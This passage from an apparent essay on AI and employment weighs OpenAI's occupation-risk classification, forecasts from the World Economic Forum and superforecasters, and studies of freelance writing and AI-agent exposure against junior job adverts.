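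| Could grow with AI | 12% |
| Less immediate change | 46% |

OpenAI's highest-risk group contains about 27 million jobs, including those of proofreaders, data-entry clerks and telemarketers. ChatGPT use is about three times as common in these occupations as in the workforce as a whole. OpenAI treats this as support for the classification but stresses that the groups aren't forecasts of job losses.

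The framework covers the right questions, but some of its most important inputs came from a language model. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify which occupations need a person and to estimate how much more people would buy if the price fell by 10 percent. Graphic design and software development came out among the fields where demand responds most to price. Freelance job posts in both fields fell anyway, so that responsiveness was not enough to protect freelancers. The estimates could still be right about how much design and software people want, because clients may meet much of the extra demand themselves with AI, which would not help designers.

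OpenAI's summary also lists software developers among the jobs likely to reorganize, a group in which demand isn't expected to grow enough to offset higher productivity. That is hard to reconcile with the high estimate of demand for software. Because the classification can place the same occupation in two groups, it gives forecasters a starting point for argument but not a reliable basis for planning.

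Other forecasts measure different things from the demand for writers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy* reports that the World Economic Forum projects 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032, with AI adding only 400,000 of them. That small net figure could still include many millions of jobs lost and gained. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports when experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expect AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates depend on the last occupation in which AI outperforms professionals, and writing is likely to be one of the first, so a forecaster can believe both that AI will soon replace a lot of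 freelance work and that the panel's dates are reasonable.

The best argument for fast change is that the freelance market changed without companies having to reorganize first. Clients stopped posting short jobs within months, using models far weaker than today's, and agents have since gone from passing 6 of the 240 projects to passing 38 in about eight months. If the odds of passing kept growing at that rate, agents would pass about 58 percent of the projects after another eight months and 91 percent after sixteen. This projection rests on only two data points, and the remaining projects may be much harder, but it shows why a score of 15.8 percent isn't reassuring. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports that US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. However, US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary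 month, and some may find AI a convenient explanation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will come more slowly, because they depend more on people and organizations than on capability. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. The evidence from writing broadly fits this argument, even though some of the losses came quickly. A shop owner could replace her copywriter immediately because she had no organization to change and could check the page herself. Most salaried work has neither advantage, and four years after ChatGPT's release, payrolls and official counts still show far smaller losses than freelance platforms do.

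The slower forecast could prove wrong if AI takes over chains of connected tasks, because the links between tasks have protected staff jobs so far. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) provides early evidence that this may be starting. The study measures a US company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moves with their weekly use, and compares this with 34.8 million job adverts. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, growth in adverts was 4.73 percent lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs and wasn't significant for senior ones. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once the study accounted for agents.

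Share prices are an indirect measure, since they may rise or fall for reasons that also affect hiring. The study also covers only public companies, and a coding agent's release is more likely to affect programmers than writers. Even so, job adverts for junior staff at large companies are a better place to look for the next change than freelance writing, where clients have already made most of the easy replacements.
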